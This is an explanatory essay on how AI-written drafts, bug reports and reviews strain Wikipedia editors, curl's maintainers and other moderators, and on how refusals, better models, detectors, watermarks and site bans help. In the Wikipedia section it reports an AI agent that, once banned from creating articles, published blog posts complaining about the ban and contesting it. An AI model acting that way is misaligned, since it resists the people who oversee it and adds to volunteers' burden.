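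An average substitution rate hides this difference between users. Suppose a model declines 100 requests, 50 from a review seller and 50 from casual users. If the seller takes 95% of its requests to another model and the casual users take 20% of theirs, the refusals prevent 2.5 of the seller's texts and 40 of the casual ones. The average substitution rate is 57.5%, but about 94% of the texts prevented are casual. Training is therefore most effective against unorganised crowds, which account monitoring can do little to stop, and least effective against the sellers that monitoring can catch.

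The same casual users can also lose out, because one who gives up may have had a good draft in mind, which the wiki then loses. This is another reason for a model to ask users whether they have read the sources rather than refuse, since those who have can say so and carry on.

The formula gives a larger reduction when fewer senders go elsewhere. Suppose again that one model writes 40% of the wiki's chatbot drafts and that its question leads half of those senders to hold back. If only 20% of the senders who hold back go elsewhere, the total falls by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16%, or 5.6 drafts a day. This is a useful reduction, but the backlog still grows by 9.4 drafts a day.

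The effect would be larger if several companies trained the same habit. If their models wrote 90% of the drafts, 60% of the senders held back and 20% of those went elsewhere, the total would fall by 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 43%, just enough to stop the backlog growing. Fewer senders might go elsewhere, because other popular chatbots would ask them the same question. But 60% is a lot to expect, and each company would be tempted to drop the question if it lost users because of it.

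A provider could measure part of this by showing the question to a random half of the people who ask for a wiki draft. It would see how many of them gave up, but not how many took their notes to another chatbot. To find that out, it could work with Wikipedia and introduce the question for drafts in one language, then compare the number of submissions with the numbers in similar languages. Suppose its model had written 40% of the chatbot drafts in that language, and half of the people using it gave up. The number of chatbot drafts would fall by 20% if none of them found another way to write their drafts. A fall of only 10% would mean that half of those who gave up did.

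## Do better models remove the harm?

A developer could also train the model to write better texts instead of declining requests. If moderators mainly struggle with invented facts, broken citations and empty paragraphs, this training should reduce their work. People may abandon a model that declines their requests, but they have no reason to leave one that serves them better. Companies already compete on accuracy, and the makers of open-weight models want it too, so nobody has to persuade them.

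The software project curl is a good test because Daniel Stenberg, who has led it for almost thirty years, kept publishing figures on its incoming security reports while the models behind many of those reports improved.

### Accurate reports at curl

By Stenberg's rough estimate, curl has thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. In April 2019 the project set up a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws. By January 2026 it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In the early years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but fewer than 5% did in 2025, when the number of reports more than doubled.

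Stenberg tried several remedies. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, he made people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports to remove the reward for making things up.

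The invented reports soon almost disappeared, but the total number of reports grew. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all involved AI, and 15–16% described a real vulnerability. Many more than before identified an ordinary bug. If the number of reports doubled and the confirmed share at least tripled, the project was confirming at least six times as many vulnerabilities as in 2025.

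Some careless reporters may have left only because curl stopped paying bounties. But people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Curl's bounty decision can't explain the trend in those projects, so better tools are the likelier cause.

The hopeful argument was therefore right about accuracy, but the maintainers' work did not shrink. By early summer they were receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg spent almost all his days verifying claims, writing patches, tracing when each flaw appeared and drafting public advisories, and his wife began to worry about his hours. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July, and within days they felt relieved and returned to work they had neglected. By October he was again describing an avalanche of reports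 that had pushed them close to their limit. The project then moved minor vulnerabilities to its public issue tracker, partly so that outsiders could help. In April Stenberg had expected to publish about 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but late in the year the count was already 81.

This flood also did a lot of good. In September a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's scanning tool, reported a flaw in curl that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was curl's first vulnerability of that severity since 2023. Stenberg argues that maintainers can't ignore such reports just because AI helped find the flaws, which endanger users either way. But maintainers also have to read many other reports about odd combinations of options that hardly anyone would use.

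### Why better reports can mean more work

Suppose a project receives 30 reports a week, of which 20% are valid, and a year later it receives 90 a week, of which 80% are valid. Dismissing a false report takes two hours, while confirming a valid one, fixing the flaw and announcing it takes five.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 30 | 90 |
| Valid reports | 6 | 72 |
| Hours spent on false reports | 48 | 36 |
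| Hours spent on valid reports | 30 | 360 |
| Total hours | 78 | 396 |

The maintainers now waste less time on false reports, but their total workload is five times as large. Part of the increase comes from the reports being more accurate, because a valid report takes longer to deal with than a false one. If the project still received only 30 reports a week but 80% were valid, the total would rise from 78 hours to 132.

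The extra hours lead to 66 more fixes a week, so not all of that time should be counted as damage. The supply of old flaws may also shrink. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg mentions a suggestion that reports will level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program random input. A wiki can't expect the same relief, because people can always find another subject to write about.

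Developers could train models to write reports that take less time to handle. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are long and call ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. A model could instead open with a short explanation, attach a script that reproduces the problem and search the project's public tracker for earlier reports of it. It could do all this within one conversation, without knowing how many other people are sending reports. If this cut the handling time for a valid report from five hours to three, the second year's total would fall to 252 hours a week, a large saving but still more than three times the first year's total.

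Duplicates are a problem in other projects too. In etn.se's *New problem*, Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network software HAProxy, describes receiving reports of the same flaw several days in a row. The security specialist Steve M. Hernandez says in the same article that the task is shifting from "filtering noise to keeping pace with real signal". According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, Torvalds complained about duplicates on the Linux kernel's private security list and pointed to new guidance for AI-assisted bug reports, which is part of a switch to handling them in public. People have less reason to report a bug if they can see it is already on a public list.

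Proposed code changes, or pull requests, can pile up in the same way. Mike McQuaid of the software installer Homebrew told GitHub that enthusiastic users had long submitted many changes that needed nearly identical review, and that AI sped this up. GitHub's limits on open pull requests address this problem because they apply to good and bad contributions alike. The company also plans to let maintainers archive unwanted pull requests, which would tidy the list but wouldn't help them decide which ones to archive.

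### Harms that accuracy leaves in place

More accurate models remove some harms. Williams mentions invented citations in otherwise legitimate papers and more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles from 2025 alone. A model that opened every source would produce far fewer false citations and so mislead fewer readers. In June 2026, though, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that newer models invent less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Wales gave no figures, and companies have released better models since.

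The hypothetical wiki's queue would grow even if every draft were accurate. Editors could check drafts faster only if they knew which senders used a reliable model.

Better models also make it harder to tell who has taken care. When programmers sent changes by mailing list, they had to learn a project's customs and format each change correctly. GitHub notes that this effort selected for people who had engaged with the project, though it didn't guarantee quality. The effort also kept out many who might have been useful. A weak model's mistakes at least exposed careless senders. With a strong model, a person who understands the change and a person who has never read it may submit the same text. GitHub is therefore considering letting people exceed its limits based on other signals, such as account age or an earlier accepted contribution, but newcomers have neither.

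### When everyone's texts are alike

Accuracy doesn't prevent homogenization either, since forty reviews can all be true and still give a reader the same information. Doshi and Hauser showed in 2024 that judges rated individual stories as more creative when writers used AI-generated ideas, but the stories were more similar to one another. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that Moon, Green and Kushlev found human essays added about two to eight times more variety of meaning to a collection than GPT-4's essays did.

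These early studies used models that companies have long since replaced, but newer work suggests the effect depends on what people use AI for. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote metaphors with AI help at different stages. Most of the loss of variety occurred when the AI supplied the ideas. When people thought of the ideas themselves, groups with varied language backgrounds still produced a more varied set. This supports asking a café's customers what they ate before writing their review, because the content then comes from them.

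Researchers usually measure how similar texts are with embeddings, the lists of numbers that Clio also uses to group conversations. Cosine similarity compares two texts by the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have little in common. The metaphor experiment compared each metaphor with the average of all the others written under the same conditions.

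In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 100 open-ended requests from real users. They asked each model for 50 responses to each request and averaged the similarity over all pairs. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different companies' models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. A DeepSeek model and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

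Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a score of 0.8 means little without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of responses as the baseline, which scored only 0.1–0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. Two descriptions of the same phone case will share many words even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, and found that 20–32% of them also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so we can't tell from these studies how much more alike the models' answers are than people's would be.

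Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the best-known example, in which 25 models compared time mostly to a river or a weaver. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, with 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier, also appearing. Most of the eleven other topics they had chosen in advance produced more variety. The time example therefore exaggerates the usual sameness, but it shows that newer models still have strong favourites.

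Such favourites may contribute to duplicate bug reports. Suppose a program has 20 undiscovered bugs and ten people each use AI to find and report one. If the tools are equally likely to find each bug, the ten reports will cover about eight different bugs. If the tools find one particular bug 80% of the time and otherwise pick evenly among the other 19, the reports will cover about three. The maintainers read ten accurate reports in both cases, but in the second case about seven are duplicates.

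### Training for variety

Models lose much of their variety in post-training, when developers teach them to be helpful. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) explains how rewards for quality cause this loss. Suppose graders score three openings for a café review at 9.0, 8.9 and 8.9. A model that uses each equally often averages 8.93, while one that always uses the first averages 9.0. Training for the highest average therefore pushes the model towards one opening, even though readers would hardly notice the difference in quality. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. It is separate from model collapse, which comes from training on other models' output.

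Larger models don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that post-training can reduce variety more in larger models, even though they are more varied beforehand. The paper's method uses annotations during training to preserve the range of meanings the model has already learned. It largely prevented this loss on four tests of diversity and balanced variety and quality better than ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

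Other developers change the rewards. *PRISM* (2026) describes methods that give extra reward for rare results or for answers that differ in meaning. It also cites research on reasoning and code showing that adding solutions to the training data doesn't help enough if training then collapses them into one dominant type.

Developers may not need to retrain a model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety of responses. Jiang and colleagues prefer to include training because it works without users having to choose the right settings. That matters for café reviews because a customer sees only one review and has no reason to ask for variety, although the provider could add the instruction to every such request.

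Training can address the sameness of these texts more directly than it can address an overloaded queue. A developer can measure how much a model's answers to the same request differ, even without knowing who will post them or where. But a model given only "nice coffee" to work from can only vary the wording or invent details. The developer also can't make the texts from a rival's model more varied.

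### AI checkers

The models that write drafts can also read them, so falling AI prices help both the people who post drafts and the sites that review them. If writing a thousand drafts costs 40 cents, a wiki can probably afford to have software read them all. How much this helps depends on how much human checking the software can replace.

Curl's experience with proposed code changes is encouraging. About 200 automated jobs test each change, and nobody needs to look at it until it passes. AI reviewers often find another problem or two after the human reviewers have finished. They have improved the code, but Stenberg says that people still catch things the AI misses, so the project uses both.

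The models are less reliable at deciding what counts as a vulnerability than at finding bugs. In May 2026 a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and the maintainers agreed with one. In November Anthropic's scanning service reported 45. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, and another 36 were ordinary bugs worth fixing. Three were not bugs, and one report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Curl had tightened its definition of a vulnerability between the two scans, which accounts for some of the gap. A checker with the same judgement would still have to leave most of these decisions to a person.

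Baltes and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer adds work if checking its comments takes longer than reviewing the change without it. It may also repeat the mistakes of the tool that wrote the code. They recommend AI for tasks whose results people can check quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports or comparing a contributor's claims with test results. GitHub is exploring software that would compare contributions with a project's guidelines and show maintainers which to read first. The makers of the AI agent OpenClaw have built bots to fight spam in their project but have not said how many hours the bots save.

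Suppose software did enough of the wiki's checking that an editor could approve or reject each draft in three minutes. With 720 minutes a day, the editors could handle 240 drafts instead of 60. After the 40 hand-written ones, they would have time for 200 chatbot drafts, nearly six times the present 35. Reports to curl increased four- to fivefold between 2024 and 2026, and if chatbot drafts grew at that rate, the added capacity might be enough for only a few years.

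The wiki could go further and let software approve drafts by itself, while editors checked a random sample. Twenty full checks a day would take four hours, no matter how many drafts arrived. If about 2% of approved drafts were bad, a month of these checks would measure that rate to within roughly one percentage point. Wales said in June that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly, because people can't trust it enough. Even with a 2% error rate, approving 1,000 drafts a day would add 20 bad articles to the wiki daily, and the editors' sample would catch fewer than one of them on average.

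## Do site rules and detection work, and at whose cost?

Wikipedia's volunteers write their rules in public, and since 2023 have tried several ways to keep out unchecked AI text. Their experience is the best available evidence on whether a community can enforce such rules and who ends up doing the work.

### Wikipedia's path to a ban

In December 2023, editors of the English-language Wikipedia started AI Cleanup, a project to find and repair poor AI-written text. It had more than 200 registered volunteers by early 2026, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer approach* (2026). The volunteers look for suspicious phrases, open the cited sources and check what else the same person has added. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes a beetle article that cited real German and French sources,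 but both were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature.

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a seven-day discussion. In August 2025, editors agreed that administrators could skip the discussion if a page plainly showed that nobody had checked the AI's output. One sign, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, is a leftover chatbot phrase such as "Here is your article about…". Citations to sources that don't exist also count, but an administrator must first rule out innocent causes such as a dead link. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that editors must be able to delete bogus articles as quickly as people can produce them.

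Speedy deletion works against careless senders, but most bad AI text is harder to spot. Wiki Education, an organisation that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, ran 3,078 new articles from its courses through Pangram Labs' detector, which flagged 178. About half the organisation's staff spent a month checking those by hand. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12, had invented sources. More than two-thirds cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. These take longer to check, because an administrator can confirm an invented source in minutes but somebody has to read a real one to see whether it supports the sentence.

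Wikipedia's first general rule on AI-written text, from November 2025, told editors not to use language models to generate new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025), which left them free to add AI-written paragraphs to existing articles. On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article text. They voted 44 to 2, although Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* gives the count as 40 to 2. Wikipedia's guideline, *Writing articles with large language models*, explains that such text often violates the site's core content policies.

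The guideline has two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's suggestions for their own writing if they review them and the model adds no content. They may also use models to translate articles from other language editions. The first exception originally covered "refinements", but the version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), published a week after the vote, allows only "basic copyedits".

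Editors had grown more worried in the preceding months. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes one who said that reports about language models were piling up and that editors "were being overwhelmed". Ellia Lebleu, who proposed the rule and co-founded AI Cleanup, also had AI agents in mind. In early March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited other pages. Lebleu told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a person with a chatbot. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that published blog posts complaining about its ban and arguing that its edits had cited verifiable sources. Even if they had, volunteers would have needed to check the edits as fast as the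 agent made them.

The German-language Wikipedia had passed a stricter ban in February, by 208 votes to 108. That majority of 65.8% was just short of the two-thirds that several opponents thought such a decision should need. The ban also covers discussion pages, and administrators can permanently block repeat offenders. One voter called the rule well-intentioned but "not enforceable" without a way to detect AI text. Supporters of the ban wanted Wikipedia to stand out as a project written by people.

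### Errors that enter by other routes

Neither ban covers every way AI mistakes can enter an article. 404 Media reported that some AI translations had swapped sources or added sentences with no source. A translator who knows both languages can catch this by comparing the two versions, but checking the citations also requires opening each source.

People can also write an article themselves and cite an AI-written website. The French news outlet Next identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia then found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). That is about one in nine of the sites.

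The German rule forbids citing recognisably AI-generated texts, but editors would have to recognise them. AI text also appears outside obscure sites. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* cites University of Maryland researchers who ran Pangram's detector on 186,000 articles from American newspapers and found AI text in more than 9%. Many of those articles may be accurate, and editors who refused to cite any of them would lose good sources along with bad ones.

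### Whether the ban reduced AI text

Pangram estimated that AI generated about 20% of new Wikipedia articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026, according to an October 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* interview with Lebleu. The fall is weak evidence that the ban worked, because the ban began on 20 March, when much of "early 2026" was already over.

Several other things changed at about the same time. Administrators had been using speedy deletion since August, the narrower guideline had existed since November, and in December editors added a filter to log edits that may contain AI text. People may also have started using newer models or rewriting their drafts more heavily, which could make AI text harder to detect. If the true share stayed at 21% but Pangram's detector went from catching 95% of AI text to catching 74%, the measured share would fall from 20% to 15.5%.

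Pangram also sells detection, so it benefits if people think AI text is common and its detector can find it. That is a reason to repeat the estimate with another company's detector, not to dismiss it. Researchers' lower figures don't contradict the estimate, because they measure other things. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, flagged just over 5% of new English articles in 2024, when fewer people used chatbots. Huang et al. (2026), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimated an effect of about 1% in certain categories of articles, but those articles include much text that people wrote before ChatGPT.

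Wiki Education's courses provide better evidence that a community can change what people submit. In autumn 2025, Wiki Education began training participants not to paste in chatbot text and checking their edits with Pangram's detector in near real time. Anyone whose text was flagged got an automatic email. Based on the earlier trend, the organisation expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles that term, but only 5% did. Of the 6,357 new editors it supported, 217 had more than one alert. The share of student-added text that was flagged peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10%, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026).

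These participants were already pasting in less AI text months before Wikipedia's ban, so the training and the quick emails are a more likely cause than the ban. However, the 25% is a forecast, not a result from an untrained comparison group. Most participants are also students whose instructors can see their work, while someone who edits Wikipedia once has no instructor and may never read the guidelines.

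Wikipedia's newest tool, a warning to people who paste in text from a chatbot, might allow a fairer test because, unlike the ban, it started on different dates in different language editions. The English edition introduced it on 24 September 2026, and the others followed on 8 October. Researchers could use the difference-in-differences method, already applied to Stack Overflow, to compare how much AI text people added to the English edition and to the others during those two weeks, though that is a short period.

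### How detectors work and how often they are wrong

Developers train most detectors to tell human writing from AI-written text by using many examples of each. Pangram trains on pairs, matching a human text with an AI-written one on the same subject and of similar length, so that the detector learns differences in style instead of subject. Other detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because generated text tends to be more predictable than human writing.

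A detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold that somebody has to choose. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing. Brooks and colleagues set their thresholds so that the detectors would flag 1% of older pages, which people had almost certainly written. If the detectors then flagged 5% of new pages, about a fifth of those flags would be mistakes.

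Recent detectors can be very accurate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of many kinds and lengths. Pangram's detector almost never flagged human text as AI-written or missed AI text. It was the only one that could keep wrongful flags to 0.5% of human texts or less without missing much more AI text. The open-source detector did worse than the commercial ones.

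In Wiki Education's own check, the detector flagged none of the student work written between 2015 and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 (*Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*, 2026). That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the detector never flags human writing. As a rule of thumb, if a detector wrongly flags none of *n* human-written texts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 texts. The check also doesn't cover people who have picked up chatbot phrasing since 2022.

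The organisation had more trouble with other kinds of text. The detector wrongly flagged some bibliographies and outlines, which contain few full sentences, so Wiki Education stopped sending alerts about them. In a few cases, the detector correctly flagged AI text, but the student had copied it from an existing Wikipedia article to improve the article. Nobody knows how much AI text the detector misses, because missed AI text looks like any other unflagged text.

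Even a small error rate matters when most posts are human. Suppose people submit 1,000 posts to a forum, 10% of which are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of the AI posts but wrongly flags 2% of the others. Then

AI posts flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

human posts flagged = 900 × 0.02 = 18.

Of the 108 flags, 83% are correct. That share would be lower on a site with less AI text, as it was for a provider's accounts, where spammers were rare.

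A detector is still useful for deciding what to read first. At 12 minutes each, checking all 1,000 posts would take 200 hours, but checking only the 108 flagged ones would take less than 22. The moderators would miss ten AI posts and any mistakes in the human-written posts they didn't read.

This is roughly how Wikipedia uses detectors. Even a very high score is not a valid reason for speedy deletion. Wiki Education uses flags to find text that probably doesn't match its sources. Its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, says current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a particular source.

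### Watermarks and pasted text

Watermarks avoid some of this guesswork because the model's maker puts the pattern there deliberately. In a common design, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to sort the model's possible next tokens into two halves, "green" and "red". The model then picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count them. In an unmarked text, about half the tokens are green by chance. For a text of *T* tokens, *G* of them green, the detector calculates

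*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T* / 2),

which shows how far the count lies above what chance would produce.

Suppose 70% of the tokens in a 200-token draft are green. Then *z* = (140 − 100) / 7.07 = 5.7, and fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would have as many green tokens. In a 40-token café review, the same 70% gives *z* = (28 − 20) / 3.16 = 2.5. About one in 120 unmarked reviews would score that high by chance, so a site that flagged reviews at that score would accuse many honest customers if it had thousands of short reviews.

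Paraphrasing weakens a watermark by replacing the marked words, and some models don't watermark their text, so a missing watermark is no evidence that a person wrote the text. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that a model produced most of the wording, but it doesn't show whether anyone checked the facts. The EU's labelling law will make watermarks more common, though moderators may struggle to access the tools that read them.

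Wikipedia's paste warning relies on a simpler clue, the hidden source information that can come with text copied from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. When someone pastes a long enough passage containing this information into Wikipedia's visual editor, a prompt appears asking whether they want to keep the text and, if so, why. Nobody is accused, and no volunteer has to spend time on it. The warning can also reach well-meaning newcomers who have never heard of the ban before they add the text to the article. But it misses text without the hidden information, and users can choose to keep the passage anyway.

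### Rules on other sites

Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers in 2022. In May 2023 the company that runs the site told its volunteer moderators to stop suspending people on suspicion of using AI, because it believed they were punishing too many innocent users. Many moderators went on strike in June, saying the new instructions left them unable to keep out wrong answers. The strike ended in August, after the two sides agreed on what evidence moderators could use. Both had reasonable complaints, since the detectors of 2023 were unreliable and the moderators had to deal with the flood of AI-written answers. So few questions are now posted on the site that it is hard to tell how much good the ban did.

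Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, writes as a researcher and as a moderator of AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer history questions. Early answers tend to rank higher on Reddit because they have more time to collect votes, so a chatbot answer can attract most of the attention while a historian is still writing. The moderators remove chatbot answers, as they have long removed jokes and one-line replies, to leave room for answers that take longer to write.

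Gilbert cites estimates that AI generates about 5% of the text on Reddit and Wikipedia and as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and partly credits volunteer moderators for the lower shares. Moderators probably do help, but people on LinkedIn are often promoting themselves professionally and may be more willing to use a chatbot. The Wikipedia figure also dates from 2024.

Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, tells users not to post comments that AI has generated or edited, because it wants conversation between people. It also asks users to email the moderators about suspected abuse instead of making accusations in the comments. AskHistorians similarly removes all public accusations of AI use. This keeps discussions on topic and protects innocent people from a pile-on, but it leaves investigation to a few moderators.

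Some sites have chosen rules that don't require anybody to recognise AI text. The computer-science section of arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of papers. Since October 2025 it has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped letting first-time authors qualify to submit with just a university email address, and they now generally need an established author to endorse them. Moderators can apply both rules quickly and without risking a false accusation. But journals and endorsers now do some of the checking, and a good review article by an unknown researcher reaches readers later.

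The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed submissions on 20 February 2023, after receiving about 500 machine-written stories that month, compared with about 700 by people. The editor, Neil Clarke, blamed websites that promote AI writing as an easy way to make money. He thought the available detectors were unreliable, and worried that fees or identity checks would shut out new writers and those in other countries. The magazine reopened in March with better ways of screening stories. Closing for three weeks gave the staff time to prepare, but it also turned away every honest writer who had a story ready. Curl's maintainers also closed to everyone when they refused all security reports for a month.

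### Who pays

Volunteers do most of the work under any rule that depends on judgement. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to "clean up after them". AI makes it easier to break this contract by accident. Wiki Education, which has paid staff, found that checking and repairing its 178 articles took far longer than students had probably spent creating them. The AI Cleanup volunteers have to find the time themselves. Moderators at AskHistorians used to judge only whether a writer knew the subject. They now also have to judge whether the writer is a person, which Gilbert calls stressful and "profoundly un-fun".

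A ban can save some of this time when the signs of AI use are clear, because an editor can point to the rule. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, praised the new guideline for being simple and clear. When the signs are unclear, editors argue about who wrote the text instead of whether it is accurate, and authorship is usually harder to settle. Critics of the German ban predicted endless debates of this kind.

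Newcomers bear the burden of enforcement because they are the least likely to know the rules and have no record of good work to protect them. A newcomer can contest a speedy deletion by pressing a button on the page and giving a reason. If the page has already been deleted, they can write to the administrator or ask for a review. These procedures are fair, but a first-time contributor may not understand them or may give up.

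False accusations also drive away established contributors. Gilbert reports that the people AskHistorians users accuse are rarely bots and often real experts. One was a famous historian who had taken part for years. The moderators have also banned real people by mistake. They allow some AI use and hear appeals, but Gilbert has seen people withdraw after being wrongly flagged.

In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run online forums, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused over an article that was mostly the editor's own work. The editor complained to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the Wikimedia Foundation, without success so far, and called the process "bruising". This is one side of a continuing dispute, but if such an experienced editor finds it hard to get a hearing, a newcomer is unlikely to do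 better.

According to Gilbert, the accused are often people who are learning English, especially in former Commonwealth countries, or who have disabilities. Early detectors also wrongly flagged many English learners. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors classed 61% of the essays as AI-generated. The best detectors now make far fewer mistakes overall, but their error rate can still be high for one group. Suppose 100 of the 900 human posts in the earlier example come from second-language writers, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of their posts and 1% of everybody else's. It then flags ten of their posts and eight of the others, for an overall error rate of 2%. Second-language writers wrote a ninth of the posts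 but receive more than half of the false accusations.

Wikipedia's editors have tried to limit this harm. The guideline warns that some people naturally write like a language model, and requires more than stylistic signs to justify sanctions. It recommends checking whether the text follows the content policies and looking at the editor's recent work. The German edition allows blocks only when the evidence is very clear. These safeguards protect innocent people but let some AI text through. David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the English rule isn't strict enough.

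Checking past work helps people who have used the same pseudonym for a long time. Barkeep49, a Wikipedia editor who prefers not to give his real name, can point to years of edits under that pseudonym. Someone who opens a new account to ask about an illness or criticise an employer has no such history. To prove that they wrote a post, they might have to share earlier drafts or reveal who they are, and they may prefer to let the post be removed.

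Wiki Education's staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the person who added it to quote the source passage that supports each claim. If they can, the text may return, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Contributors therefore do the checking that would otherwise fall to volunteers, and they don't have to give their real names. In a survey, 87% of the instructors who had received alerts found them somewhat or very useful.

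The procedure suits an encyclopedia, where every claim should have a source, but it can't help a customer defend an honest café review. It also takes up the time of people who did nothing wrong. If each person needed an hour to find the passages, the 18 people wrongly flagged in the earlier example would lose 18 hours in total.
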